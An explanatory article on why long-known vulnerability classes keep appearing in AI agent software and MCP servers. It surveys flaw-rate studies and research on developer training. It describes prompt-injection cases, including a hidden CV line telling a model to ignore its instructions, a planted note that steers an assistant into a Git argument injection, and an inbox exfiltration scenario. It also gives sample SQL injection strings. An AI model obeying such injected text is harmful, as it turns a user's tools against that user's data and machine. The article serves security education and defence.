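# Why long-understood vulnerability classes keep shipping in new AI agent products

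## Background: the flaw classes and how AI agents are built

A vulnerability class is a kind of security flaw with one underlying cause, and the same class can appear in thousands of unrelated products. SQL injection, cross-site scripting, command injection, path traversal and memory-safety bugs are among the oldest. Public descriptions of them are more than twenty-five years old, and free guides, standard libraries and some programming languages provide ways to prevent them. New software still ships with these flaws, including the software around AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or reading mail, and carries them out through tools.

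Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes mcp-server-git, a small program that lets an AI assistant work with Git, the tool most programmers use to track changes to their code. Versions before 2025.12.17 had two critical flaws, a command injection and a path traversal. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) examined these and four other flaws in agent software. They found that all six belonged to well-understood classes with established defences, and that none had required a novel attack technique. Because the researchers picked the six as representative cases, they cannot show how common such flaws are, but they do show that flaws with known defences still occur in agent software.

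Well-understood flaws kept shipping in software before AI agents existed. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI noted that others had considered SQL injection an "unforgivable" vulnerability since at least 2007. Attackers had recently exploited an SQL injection flaw in a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations.

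### SQL injection, worked through

Most websites keep their data in a database, and the website's code puts questions to the database in a query language, usually SQL. Suppose a company's phone directory has a box in which a visitor types a name. The simplest way to build the query is to join strings:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE name='" + name + "'"
```

If the visitor types `Ada`, the database receives this:

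```
SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE name='Ada'
```

The single quotation marks tell the database where the value starts and stops. Now suppose the visitor types `Ada' SELECT * FROM salaries --` instead. The same line of code produces:

```
SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE name='Ada' SELECT * FROM salaries --'
```

The visitor's quotation mark closes the value early, so the database reads the text after it as a second command. The two hyphens begin a comment, so the database ignores the stray quotation mark at the end. It runs both commands, which lets the visitor read the salary table through a box meant for names.

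The example adapts one from *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), an early public account of the flaw published in the hacker magazine Phrack on Christmas Day. The original example concerned Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5, which accepted several commands in one line. According to the article, Microsoft was told of this and said it was not a problem.

Cleaning the input, for instance by doubling every quotation mark so that the database treats it as part of the value, works only if the programmer applies the right rule at every place where input enters a query. One of Microsoft's page formats already doubled quotation marks automatically, but rain.forest.puppy bypassed it. A search by phone number puts the number into the query without quotation marks, so an attacker can enter `5551212 SELECT * FROM salaries` and add a second command without using any. CISA and the FBI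 call such cleaning techniques brittle and hard to enforce at scale.

A parameterised query takes another route. The programmer writes the query with a gap in it and hands over the value separately:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE name = ?"
database.run(query, [name])
```

The database works out the structure of the query before it looks at the value, so whatever the visitor types can only fill the gap. Given the earlier hostile entry, the database looks for an employee whose name is the whole string, hyphens included, and finds nobody. The 1998 article already ended with similar advice, which was to keep raw SQL out of web applications and pass the user's input as parameters to procedures stored on the database server. MySQL, one of the most widely used databases, added its version, called prepared statements, in 2004.

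A gap can stand for a value but not for a table name, so a program that lets users pick the table still has to build the query as text and check the choice against a fixed list. One sample file that came with Microsoft's web server in the 1990s took the table name straight from the web request.

### The other classes

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is the same mistake with a web page in place of a query. A site inserts one person's text into a page that another person views. If the text contains a script, the viewer's browser runs it as if it were the site's own code. The script can read what the victim types into a form or change what the page shows. The name comes from one site's code ending up in another site's pages. The CERT Coordination Center, a security response body at Carnegie Mellon University, described the flaw in an advisory of 2 February 2000 and told developers to encode or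 filter whatever they put into pages. Shockro (2000), forwarding the advisory to the Bugtraq security mailing list within a day, asked whether there was really anything seriously harmful in it. Encoding by hand fails the first time somebody forgets it. Reliable prevention came later, with page templates that automatically encode each inserted value according to where in the page it appears. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, an account of a decade's work by Google's security engineers, describes how the company built such templates into its web frameworks from roughly the mid-2010s.

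Command injection puts hostile text into a command that the operating system runs. Suppose a program creates a folder by joining `mkdir ` to whatever the user typed and passing the result to the system's command interpreter. The interpreter reads a semicolon as the end of a command, so it will also run anything the user adds after one. CERT was warning web programmers about this by 1996, after it turned up in sample code for two popular web servers. Programmers could already prevent it, because since the 1970s Unix has let one program start another and pass the arguments as a separate list, with no interpreter in between. For Python, CISA and the FBI's *Secure by Design Alert* from July 2024 recommends calling the built-in function `os.mkdir()` or, failing that, passing the command and the user's text as two items of a list.

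Path traversal tricks a program into opening files outside its permitted folder, usually with `../`, which means "one folder up" in a file path. The 1998 Phrack article used it against a demonstration page in Microsoft's web server, which would display any file on the same drive. A program can prevent this by resolving the path to its final form and then checking that the result is inside the permitted folder. Programs that check before resolving remain vulnerable. This defence has no launch date because it is a procedure rather than a product, but CISA and the FBI's *Secure by Design Alert* of May 2024 treats it as known. At that time, CISA's list of flaws that attackers were using included 55 path traversal flaws.

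Memory-safety bugs let a program read or write memory it should not touch. In a buffer overflow, the program writes past the end of the space it set aside, and an attacker who controls the excess data can often take over the program. In a use-after-free bug, the program keeps using memory it has already released. These bugs were public knowledge by November 1988, when the Morris worm spread across the early internet partly through a buffer overflow. They occur in languages such as C and C++, which rely on the programmer to keep every memory access valid. Java, which manages memory automatically, brought a dependable alternative into mainstream use in 1995. Rust, whose compiler checks memory safety before the program runs, reached its first stable version in 2015.

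In a breakdown of 24 flaws in agent software by He and colleagues, command injection and path traversal are the most common categories. Memory-safety bugs are not a category, probably because much of this software is written in Python and TypeScript, which manage memory for the programmer. Both languages still let a programmer join strings into a command.

### How an agent carries out an action

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message. An agent adds a program around the model that turns some of the model's output into actions. Take a developer who asks a coding assistant to review a change that a stranger has proposed to a project:

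1. The program assembles the text that the model will read: standing instructions from the assistant's maker, the developer's request, and a description of each tool on offer.
2. The model produces text. When the task calls for a tool, this text follows a set format and gives the tool's name and its arguments, for example `git_diff` and the name of the branch to compare.
3. Ordinary code, of the kind programmers have always written, reads this request and carries it out. Here it runs Git.
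4. The program adds Git's output to the text, and the model reads everything again before it picks another tool or answers the developer.

Until late 2024, makers of AI applications wrote a separate connection to each tool or data source. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic announced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that replaced these connections with a common format (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI application. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the server lists each tool with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs it takes. The application contains a client for each server, which sends the model's calls to the server and returns the results. Anyone can write a server, and Yang, Zheng and colleagues describe the code inside it as "ordinary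 code, subject to ordinary flaws".

Some servers run on remote machines, but many run on the user's own computer, usually through the STDIO transport. In this mode, according to the Model Context Protocol specification, the client launches the server as a subprocess, a second program under its control, and the two exchange messages over the standard input and output channels. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification of 28 July keeps this arrangement. It is convenient because the two programs can communicate without a network connection. But connecting to a tool then means running a command on the user's machine, and the server may have direct access to the user's files, as the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns.

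Text from strangers can enter an agent at several points. The most obvious is the tool's output in step 4, which may include a web page, an email or a repository file that anyone could have written. The model reads this output alongside the user's request. Tool descriptions are another entry point, because the model treats them as trusted context and a malicious server author can write one that steers the model. Once hostile text has influenced the model, the arguments in step 2 are suspect as well. Code that passes such an argument to a command line is vulnerable in the same way as the phone directory that joined a visitor's text into its query.

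Two further entry points do not need the model. The first is the setting that holds the launch command for a STDIO server. The security company Cantina observes that if a product lets a model, a user or an editable configuration file influence that setting, it gives untrusted input a way to run programs on the machine. In the desktop application Dive, which had this type of weakness, a crafted link could install an attacker's server configuration without adequate confirmation from the user. The second is outside data that developers' tools process. Orval, a program that generates code from a web service's published description, copied a summary field from that description into its output without cleaning it, so a malicious description could run code on the developer's computer.

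### Old flaws, old flaws reached through the model, and prompt injection

News of an attack on an AI agent may refer to any of three different things, which call for different repairs.

The simplest is an old flaw in the ordinary code around the model. Until version 1.24.0, the software kit that many developers use to build MCP programs in TypeScript had its protection against DNS rebinding off by default. In DNS rebinding, an attacker's web address first points to the attacker's computer and then to the victim's own machine, so that a page in the victim's browser can talk to programs meant to be private. With the protection off, a malicious page could reach an MCP server running on the same computer without involving a model. He et al. found that flaws in servers generally were also "directly exploitable without any LLM involvement" and were more numerous than flaws in clients.

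An attacker can also exploit an old flaw through the model, as with the command injection flaw in Anthropic's Git server. Suppose the stranger's proposed change contains a note telling any AI assistant to compare a branch whose name begins with `--output=`. If the assistant obeys, it calls `git_diff` with that text as the argument, and the server passes the text to Git unchecked. Git treats anything that begins with two hyphens as an option, and this one makes it write its output to a file the attacker chooses. He et al. count the flaw as command injection, though the title they cite for its public record uses "argument injection", a close relative in which the attacker slips an option into a legitimate command. The difference matters in practice because passing arguments as a separate list does not stop an option, so the code must also check that a branch name really is one. The model followed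 a stranger's instructions and the server failed to check its input, but only the server's fault was a bug in the usual sense. Anthropic fixed it in the usual way, by sanitising the arguments. An attacker who controlled the client could have exploited the same bug without the model.

Prompt injection proper is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's or the developer's. It needs no bug in the surrounding code. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter's code may all be correct. Similarly, if an assistant that can send mail reads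 a message asking it to forward the user's invoices to an outside address and complies, the mail tool is working as its programmer intended.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that a system treats data as instructions, but David C considers the comparison dangerous. Databases distinguish between a query and a value, and parameterised queries enforce that separation. A language model predicts what comes next in a single stream of text, with no built-in separation between instructions to follow and data to read, so prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection.

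If a careful programmer repaired all the ordinary code, the exposed local server and the unchecked Git argument would be gone, but prompt injection would remain, along with whatever the agent's tools can legitimately do. A model that could never be misled would still leave the local server open to a hostile web page. So the difficulty of securing language models cannot by itself explain why an official server passed unchecked text to Git, and an explanation of that lapse may do little to explain prompt injection.

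### The rival explanations

CISA and the FBI attribute SQL injection to developers' inattention to security best practices. Applied to agents, this explanation is that developers do not know about the old flaws or do not notice them in their own code. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, a paper by Google engineers, argues that even experts make mistakes when a language or library requires them to be careful every time, which would make unsafe functions and defaults the cause. An economic explanation is that makers keep shipping the flaws because their customers and the public bear the consequences. Another explanation, which applies only to prompt injection, is that developers cannot remove the flaw because no complete fix exists. Finally, the recurrence may have no special cause. Agent products involve a large amount of new code and an unusual number of people searching it for flaws,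 which might produce as many reports in any young field of software.

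## How often known flaws turn up in agent products, and whether that is unusual

The public record of flaws in agent software is short. In the CVE database, a public list of reported vulnerabilities, He and colleagues found 119 entries from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned MCP. Most had nothing to do with AI, because chip packaging, industrial control and other fields use the same abbreviation. After discarding those, along with duplicates and unconfirmed entries, the researchers kept 24. Seven were command injections, five were path traversals, and four were other flaws that allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own code on someone else's machine. In 18 of the 24, the software passed outside input to a sensitive operation without checking it properly.

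The number of CVEs depends heavily on who is looking for them. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *VIPER-MCP* that a single scan led to 67 new CVEs. That exceeds the 63 disclosures they collected from everyone else for 2025 and 2026, covering MCP servers in the programming languages their software could analyse. To learn how common the flaws are, researchers have to examine software with no reported flaws, and several teams have now done so, mostly for MCP servers. Clients and software kits, which account for 13 of He and colleagues' 24 flaws, have had less attention.

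### What the published rates measure

Published figures for the share of MCP servers with security problems range from about 3% to 82%, with some outside that range. Much of the spread comes from what researchers count: servers that do something risky, servers flagged by a scanner, flaws confirmed with a working exploit, or flaws an outsider can reach on a running server.

The security company Endor Labs examined 2,614 MCP implementations. *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that 82% used file operations prone to path traversal, 67% used functions related to code injection and 34% used functions related to command injection. The 82% is the share of servers using file operations where a careless programmer could make a mistake, so it would include a server that checked every path correctly before opening a file. *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate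 and Compagna, 2025), by two of the company's researchers, describes the figure more carefully, as the share of servers using sensitive functions that "require careful security controls".

Results from scanners that look for the mistakes themselves vary almost as widely. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) ran code analysers over 222 Python servers, each with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. The analysers flagged at least one weakness in 191 of them, or 86%. Missing authorisation checks made up the largest share of the 15,962 findings, and SQL injection made up 6.7%. Path traversal turned up in 82 servers. The security vendor Enkrypt AI reports command injection in 28% of the servers it scanned and path traversal in 19%. According to *AgentBound* (2025), Hasan and colleagues ran a conventional vulnerability detector over 1,899 servers and found flaws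 in only about 7%, most often exposed credentials. *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026) lists that 7% beside a figure of 66% from the same study, but the 66% is for "code smells", signs of poorly organised code that may have no bearing on security.

A scanner's flag is weak evidence that a server has a flaw. Sun and colleagues tried two existing scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 others that two experts had checked and found clean. Cisco's scanner, which relies largely on the descriptions of a server's tools, flagged 35 of the flawed servers and 32 of the clean ones. MCPSafetyScanner flagged 47 of the flawed servers and 56 of the clean ones. Sun and colleagues were presenting a rival program, and the experts had checked the clean servers only for the kinds of flaw that program covers. Even so, if a scanner flags clean servers about as often as flawed ones, its totals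 are almost no guide to how many servers have a flaw.

Confirming flaws by hand brings the numbers down sharply. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used an AI agent to read the code in more than 19,000 MCP server repositories for TrendAI, the research arm of a security company. The agent flagged 17,558 flaws. A second pass with instructions to be more critical kept just over 15,000. The researchers drew 2,287 of these at random and had a different model check them, which left 438. They reviewed those themselves and confirmed 93 as exploitable, or 4.1% of the 2,287. SQL injection accounted for 26% of the confirmed flaws, remote code execution for 22.5% and path traversal for 19%.

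Their headline estimate, that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories (3.1% to 8.6%) are exploitable, does not follow from these results. Oliveira and Fiser multiplied the number of repositories by 4.1%, which is a share of flagged flaws. Applying that share to the roughly 15,000 flagged flaws that the sample came from gives about 610 exploitable flaws, or about 1,000 if the checking model wrongly rejected 40% of the real ones, as the researchers pessimistically assume. The number of affected repositories would be lower, because some contain several flaws. However, these totals exclude any flaws the first agent missed, and nobody measured how many there were.

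Sun and colleagues applied a stricter test by requiring that an attack work through a language model. Their program first checks whether an argument to a tool can reach a dangerous function, such as one that runs a command. It then writes a prompt, gives it to a model connected to the server, records what the server does, and revises the prompt until the attack works or the attempts run out. Models often made the attack fail by cleaning up its text. With a server called context-sync, the model kept escaping the quotation marks and semicolons that the injected command needed, and the command had no visible effect until the eighth round.

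Across 39,884 repositories, the program confirmed 106 flaws, about one for every 376 repositories. This is a minimum because the program does not cover SQL injection, the class that Oliveira and Fiser confirmed most often. It does cover command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. In a test on the 130 servers with known flaws, it missed only 10, but it had originally found the flaws in 67 of those servers itself.

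*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate, with 253 flaws across 118 of 273 servers (43%). Its program sends each tool hostile inputs for a minute and checks whether the tool does something its own description rules out, such as opening a file outside its permitted folder. The researchers then reproduced the results and read the code, which cut 508 candidates to 253. One of the flaws led a server to delete files outside its workspace on the researchers' own machine.

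Most of the 253 are less dramatic. In 115 cases a tool returned hostile text without escaping it, and 58 were log injections, which let an attacker forge lines in a program's log. Another 64 were path traversals. Only 3 were command injections, whereas Enkrypt AI reported them in 28% of servers. The 273 servers were also a selected group. Ananto and colleagues started with 13,875 records, narrowed them to Python and JavaScript projects with at least ten stars, and kept the servers where at least one tool ran successfully without a password or outside service they lacked.

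Researchers also disagree about when a working attack counts as a flaw. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 27,123 findings from 10,121 servers. Of the 150 findings tried in an isolated test environment, 124 worked, or 83%, compared with Oliveira and Fiser's 4.1%. Better software may account for part of the gap, but the rules differed too. Zha and colleagues assumed an attacker who could already call the server's tools. Oliveira and Fiser set aside 56.4% of the flaws they reviewed by hand because of the surrounding context. For example, they would reject an SQL injection that let someone write to a database if the server already allowed that person to write to it.

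Reviewers could disagree about whether one of Zha and colleagues' examples is a flaw. A server has one tool that writes files and another that runs any command except a few forbidden ones, such as `rm`, which deletes files. The attacker writes the forbidden command into a script and then runs the script. Zha and colleagues count this as a flaw because the block on `rm` has failed. A stricter reviewer could object that anyone allowed to run commands on a machine can already do great damage to it.

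A flaw in a public repository may do no harm if nobody runs the code. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) therefore looked for MCP servers that were answering requests on the internet in July 2026. Padilla found 640, ran automated attacks against 414 of them and confirmed 68 flaws by hand. Most of the servers also lacked the protocol's optional login system, largely because of the protocol's design. One of the 68 flaws was in a document-search server that put the user's text straight into an SQL query. When Padilla sent it `' OR 1=1 --`, which adds a condition that is always true, the reply became much longer.

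At most 16% of the tested servers had one of these flaws, and the share is lower if some servers had several. The automated results alone would have made the problem look bigger, because they indicated command injection on 38 servers and request forgery on 29. Internet scans leave out servers that run on the user's own computer. Padilla thinks these may be the majority, and hostile text can still reach them through the model.

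### Six analysers on the same servers

The studies examined different servers and counted different things. Ananto and colleagues ran their own analyser and five others on the same 273 servers to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Analyser | What it reports | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A language model's verdict on each tool | 119 | 44% |
| ToFu | Hostile inputs that a running tool mishandled, checked by hand | 118 | 43% |
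| CodeQL | Code that matches known bad patterns | 95 | 35% |
| ToolFuzz | Tools that fail or return wrong answers | 92 | 34% |
| VIPER-MCP, first stage | Routes from a tool's argument to a dangerous function | 48 | 18% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Suspicious tool descriptions, or code that does not match them | 46 | 17% |
| VIPER-MCP, second stage | Attacks that worked through a model | 11 | 4% |

At least one analyser flagged 206 of the servers, or 75%. This figure and the 4% come from the same sample, so a writer could make the results look frightening or reassuring by choosing which one to quote.

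For example, CodeQL raised 59 alerts on a server for Google's office software, while ToFu raised none. Many of CodeQL's alerts on this server and two similar ones were for issues such as logging variables with sensitive names, which an attacker can't necessarily exploit. ToFu's clean result was also weak evidence that the server was safe, because only one of the server's tools would work without a Google account. Even the 11 confirmed attacks are open to dispute, because four were against tools meant to run whatever code the user supplies, and Ananto and colleagues did not regard those four as flaws.

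Repeating a test can also change which flaws it finds. Ananto and colleagues ran their program three times with the same settings. Each run produced about 430 candidate flaws before anyone checked them by hand, but only 342 appeared in all three.

Most studies that counted only serious flaws with a working attack found them in between a fraction of 1% and a few per cent of public servers. The 64 path traversals that Ananto and colleagues confirmed, and Padilla's live tests, suggest a higher rate. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) identified 833 vulnerable servers in a study covering 67,057, but its code inspection was separate from its survey of registries, so dividing 833 by 67,057 may not give a true rate.

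### The case that agent software is nothing special

A rate of a few per cent could be alarming or ordinary, depending on the rate in other software. One view is that any large body of new code would show a similar rate if it were examined as closely.

There is a lot of new code, and much of it is not the work of professional teams. Kennedy reports that developers created as many as 1,021 MCP servers in a single week. Plate and Compagna found that individuals had built 75% of the servers in their survey. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned. Of the 464 live servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 were gone three days later. Padilla compares this to the early years of npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, where large numbers of single authors published code with little security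 review. Security flaws are common in hobby projects, whether or not a language model is involved.

Researchers also search agent software hard for flaws. One scan by Sun and colleagues produced more CVEs than they could find from everyone else, and Padilla, working alone, filed 68 security advisories in about ten weeks. Small projects in less popular fields probably get far less attention, so their flaws stay out of the record and agent software looks worse by comparison.

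AI has also made searching for flaws faster. Oliveira and Fiser used language models because they could not have read 19,000 repositories by hand in a reasonable time, and both Sun and colleagues and Zha and colleagues relied on such models too. These methods are not limited to agent software. If they are raising the number of reports everywhere, a rise in reports about agents needs no separate explanation. Agent flaws are also a tiny share of all reported flaws. Software of all kinds accounts for tens of thousands of new CVEs a year, while Sun and colleagues collected 130 flawed MCP servers from two years of disclosures, including their own.

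This explanation plausibly accounts for the number of reports, but it is less convincing about who makes the mistakes, because they also appear in popular and official products. Kumar and colleagues studied only servers with a following, and their analysers flagged 86% of them. The Framelink server, which connects AI assistants to the design program Figma, had more than 600,000 downloads when researchers found that it built a system command by joining strings, including the user's input. Bytebot, an agent that operates a computer on the user's behalf, had 11,000 stars on GitHub. Its tool for writing files put the unchecked file path into a command that ran with full administrator rights inside its container. Anthropic's Git server, another example, was an official product.

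Padilla's data on disappearing servers also suggest that the worst servers were not mostly throwaways, since throwaways should vanish faster than the rest. Of the 41 servers that Padilla's scan had rated critical, 9 (22%) were gone after three days, compared with 42% of all the servers. The numbers are small and a program assigned the ratings, so this is a hint at most.

Extra scrutiny also has a limited effect on rates. It adds to the number of CVEs, but a scanner that checks every repository in a collection covers well-known and obscure projects alike. Oliveira and Fiser's 93 flaws came from a random sample of flags, so their selection did not depend on publicity. However, their result lacks a comparable figure for ordinary software.

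If new code of every kind contains command injections at the same rate, as the deflationary view holds, their presence in agent products needs no explanation specific to agents. But that would not explain why new code still contains flaws that programmers have known how to prevent since the 1990s. Ignorance, unsafe functions and misaligned incentives would all remain possible causes.

### What a fair comparison would need

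To test whether the rate of flaws is unusual, researchers could run the same analyser on MCP servers and on packages unrelated to AI. Reviewers would then check a sample of the reported flaws from each group by hand, without knowing which group each came from. The packages should resemble the servers in language, size, popularity and number of authors. Age matters especially because users and maintainers of an older package have had years to find its bugs. Public repositories usually keep old versions, so researchers could test each package as it stood when it was the same age as the servers.

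Comparing software that does similar things matters at least as much. A package that formats dates has little opportunity for path traversal, whereas many MCP servers exist to open files or run commands. Better comparisons would be chat bots that run administrative commands, plugins for code editors, or small web services in front of a database. It would help to count flaws per risky operation as well as per package, for example by finding how many of the places where a program opens a file whose name came from outside lack a proper check.

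The two counts together could separate explanations that one count alone could not. If MCP servers had more flaws per package than other packages but the same number per risky operation, the likely reason would be that they perform more risky operations. If they also had more flaws per operation, the cause would be something about how people write agent software, perhaps a habit of trusting whatever the model sends or a reliance on AI-written code. Oliveira and Fiser found signs of AI-written code in 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws. If both rates matched those of other packages, that would be strong evidence for the deflationary view.

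None of the scans made this comparison. They covered only MCP servers, including the 130 clean servers that Sun and colleagues used as a check. The closest is an observation by He and colleagues that 21 of the 24 flaws they studied were rated high or critical in severity, a larger share than in software generally. They warn that the sample is small and includes only flaws that someone chose to disclose. They also suggest that an ordinary mistake in an MCP server can do more damage because these servers often have privileged access to files, databases and other services. That would raise the severity ratings even if programmers made mistakes no more often than elsewhere.

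## The view that developers do not know or do not notice

A programmer who inserts untrusted text into a command may never have heard of command injection, or may know about it and fail to notice it in the code. Both cases produce the same flaw, but training helps only in the first and a reminder only in the second. CISA and the FBI attribute SQL injection to inattention to security best practices, which does not distinguish between these causes.

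### What programmers are taught

Some developers may not know about these vulnerability classes. Individuals build most MCP servers, and some of them may have had no security training. Even a computer science degree may not provide any.

In *');DROP TABLE textbooks;--*, Taylor and Sakharkar (2019) examined seven database textbooks used by the top fifty US computer science departments. Five never mentioned SQL injection, including the most popular one, which 16 departments assigned. Two printed injectable code as the way to write a query. One of those two discussed SQL injection, but explained what was wrong with its unsafe example only two pages later, so a student skimming for code could easily copy the unsafe version.

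The same books were much better at showing the safe method than at explaining it. Of the 59 examples that put a user's input into a query, 55 used parameters. A student could therefore learn parameterised queries as a matter of style and, as Taylor and Sakharkar point out, see no danger in an online tutorial that joins strings instead.

Courses on how computers run programs have a similar gap. For *How Secure are our Computer Systems Courses?* (2020), Almansoori, Lam and colleagues collected more than 760,000 lines of C and C++ from such courses at 16 leading US universities. Students often used `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits, and `system`, which passes text to the operating system's command interpreter. Their instructors' code and slides used the same functions, and students' choice of functions correlated strongly with their instructors'. These findings prove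 little alone, because a call to `strcpy` can be harmless and students often build on code their instructors hand out. But many of these universities offer security only as an advanced elective, so a student can graduate without hearing why the functions are dangerous.

Ignorance is most plausible for prompt injection, a term that dates only from 2022. David C writes that even experienced web developers do not understand it well, and that many, but not all, courses on building AI systems cover it. Experience can also lead people to misunderstand it, as many of the security professionals David C had spoken to assumed that it works like SQL injection. This is one specialist's impression rather than a survey finding, though David C is well placed to judge.

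### Where programmers look for answers

Programmers look up what they haven't been taught, and Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) tested whether the source they use affects the security of their code. They gave 54 Android developers, most of them students, four short tasks, such as storing a user's login details on a phone. The instructions did not mention security. One group could use only Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, a second only Android's official documentation, a third only two books, and a fourth any source. The researchers had checked that each source contained a secure answer to every task.

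| Permitted source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) | 17 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) | 10 |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73%) | 10 |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) | 3 |

Stack Overflow users produced exactly as many secure solutions as users of the official documentation, although the percentages make Stack Overflow look harmful. They also produced 17 solutions that worked but were insecure. Developers using the official documentation more often failed to get anything working in the 20 to 30 minutes allowed, which an employer would rarely accept. Those in the free-choice group began by reading the official pages, then often pasted code from Stack Overflow as time ran out.

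The code they pasted could easily be insecure. *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016), the original paper on the experiment, reports that only 17% of the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants opened contained secure code. In *Stack overflow considered harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) looked for security-related code from the site in published Android apps. Of the apps that contained any, 97.9% had at least one insecure piece.

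The 14 professionals in the experiment finished more tasks than the other participants, but their working solutions were no more secure. Participants were supposed to think aloud, and in 79% of the tasks they never mentioned security. The results therefore fit ignorance and inattention about equally well. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary whether people are thinking about security while keeping everything else the same.

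### Asking for security

For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues gave 20 computer science students up to a working day each to write the registration code for a social network. A careful programmer stores a salted hash of each password, a scrambled version from which a thief cannot easily recover the original, instead of the password itself. The researchers told ten students to store passwords securely and told the other ten that the study was about the usability of programming frameworks.

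Ten of the students were not asked to store passwords securely, and none of them did. Of the ten who were asked, seven at least hashed the passwords, and four of those seven met the researchers' standard for good practice. The request mattered more than expertise. The student with the lowest self-rated security expertise, who had been asked, wrote code that met the standard. One of the two with the highest rating, who had not been asked, saved the passwords as plain text. In a pilot round, some students already knew how to store passwords securely but went back and added it to their code only after reading questions about it in the closing survey.

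The team then extended the experiment to 40 students. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* reports that 14 of the 20 students who were asked to store passwords securely tried to do so, compared with 2 of the 20 who were not asked, both of whom gave up. More than half of the students whose code was insecure said they would have done better for a real employer.

For *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers to write the same registration code. They excluded one who suspected it was a study. On the first attempt, 13 of the 21 freelancers whose instructions asked for secure password storage delivered some form of it, compared with 4 of the 21 whose instructions did not.

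Asking the freelancers for security did not give them knowledge they lacked. Five of the 13 used MD5, a function so fast that an attacker can test huge numbers of guesses against it. Across both groups, eight freelancers at some point used Base64, which only rewrites text in another alphabet, so anyone can reverse it. One freelancer, asked to add security after submitting plain text, called it "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes.

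Other freelancers thought it was up to the client to ask for security, and one wanted an extra €20 to add it. They had not forgotten or misunderstood it, and better teaching would not change their view of the job, which has more to do with who pays for security than with how well developers understand it.

*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) compares the students and freelancers with 36 developers employed by companies. The company developers submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, and they too did better when asked for security. Nobody knows how closely password storage resembles injection in this respect. But a request for a tool that lets an assistant use Git leaves out security in the same way. It describes what the tool should do for a cooperative user and does not mention hostile branch names.

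### Looking straight at the flaw

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, studied flaws closer to those in agent software. Without mentioning security, they asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. For 80 of the reviewers, the change included a database query built by joining strings.

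Of those 80 reviewers, 52 (65%) spotted the SQL injection unaided. The researchers then told everyone that the code had a vulnerability, without naming the type, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 (16%) found it, and 15 (19%) still did not. The 13 said they had needed a reminder to think about security, which suggests that they knew the flaw but had not noticed it. The 15 most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience. Some of the 13 might have found the flaw on a second look without the warning, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

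The other 66 reviewers reviewed code with a less well-known form of the same mistake. The program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could enter a negative amount and profit from it. Only 14 reviewers noticed the vulnerability on their own, 7 more found it with the help of the warning, and 45 never found it. Several mistook an ordinary bug that the researchers had planted in the same code for the vulnerability.

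In both versions, the root cause was that the program trusted outside input. The versions differed in whether the code matched an attack that reviewers had seen before. Knowing about SQL injection seems to largely mean recognising one pattern, and that knowledge does not carry over well to cases that look different. Such cases are common in agent software, where hostile text arrives as a neatly formatted function argument from a model the developer chose, rather than through a web form. The developer may not think of it as outside input.

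### When a language model writes the code

A model that writes code has been trained on far more text about injection than any student has read, so ignorance should be a weaker explanation for its mistakes. But one of the first experiments, published by Perry and colleagues in 2023, found that people with access to an assistant based on an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Models have changed so much since then that this result is now only of historical interest.

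*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compares programs written by recent models with Stack Overflow answers for the same common tasks. For database lookups, a substantial fraction of the human answers concatenated user input into the query, which allows SQL injection, the best-known vulnerability. The models almost always used parameters, so a developer who copies from a model is now less likely to introduce this flaw than one who copies from Stack Overflow.

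The textbook pattern is easiest to see in a short database lookup, and human reviewers also do best there. Real servers pose harder problems. Oliveira and Fiser trace the SQL injections they confirmed in MCP servers to protection mechanisms that failed, which means someone had seen the danger and tried to prevent it. The remote code execution flaws often came from wrappers around well-known command-line programs, where the wrapper's author has to know how the program interprets its arguments.

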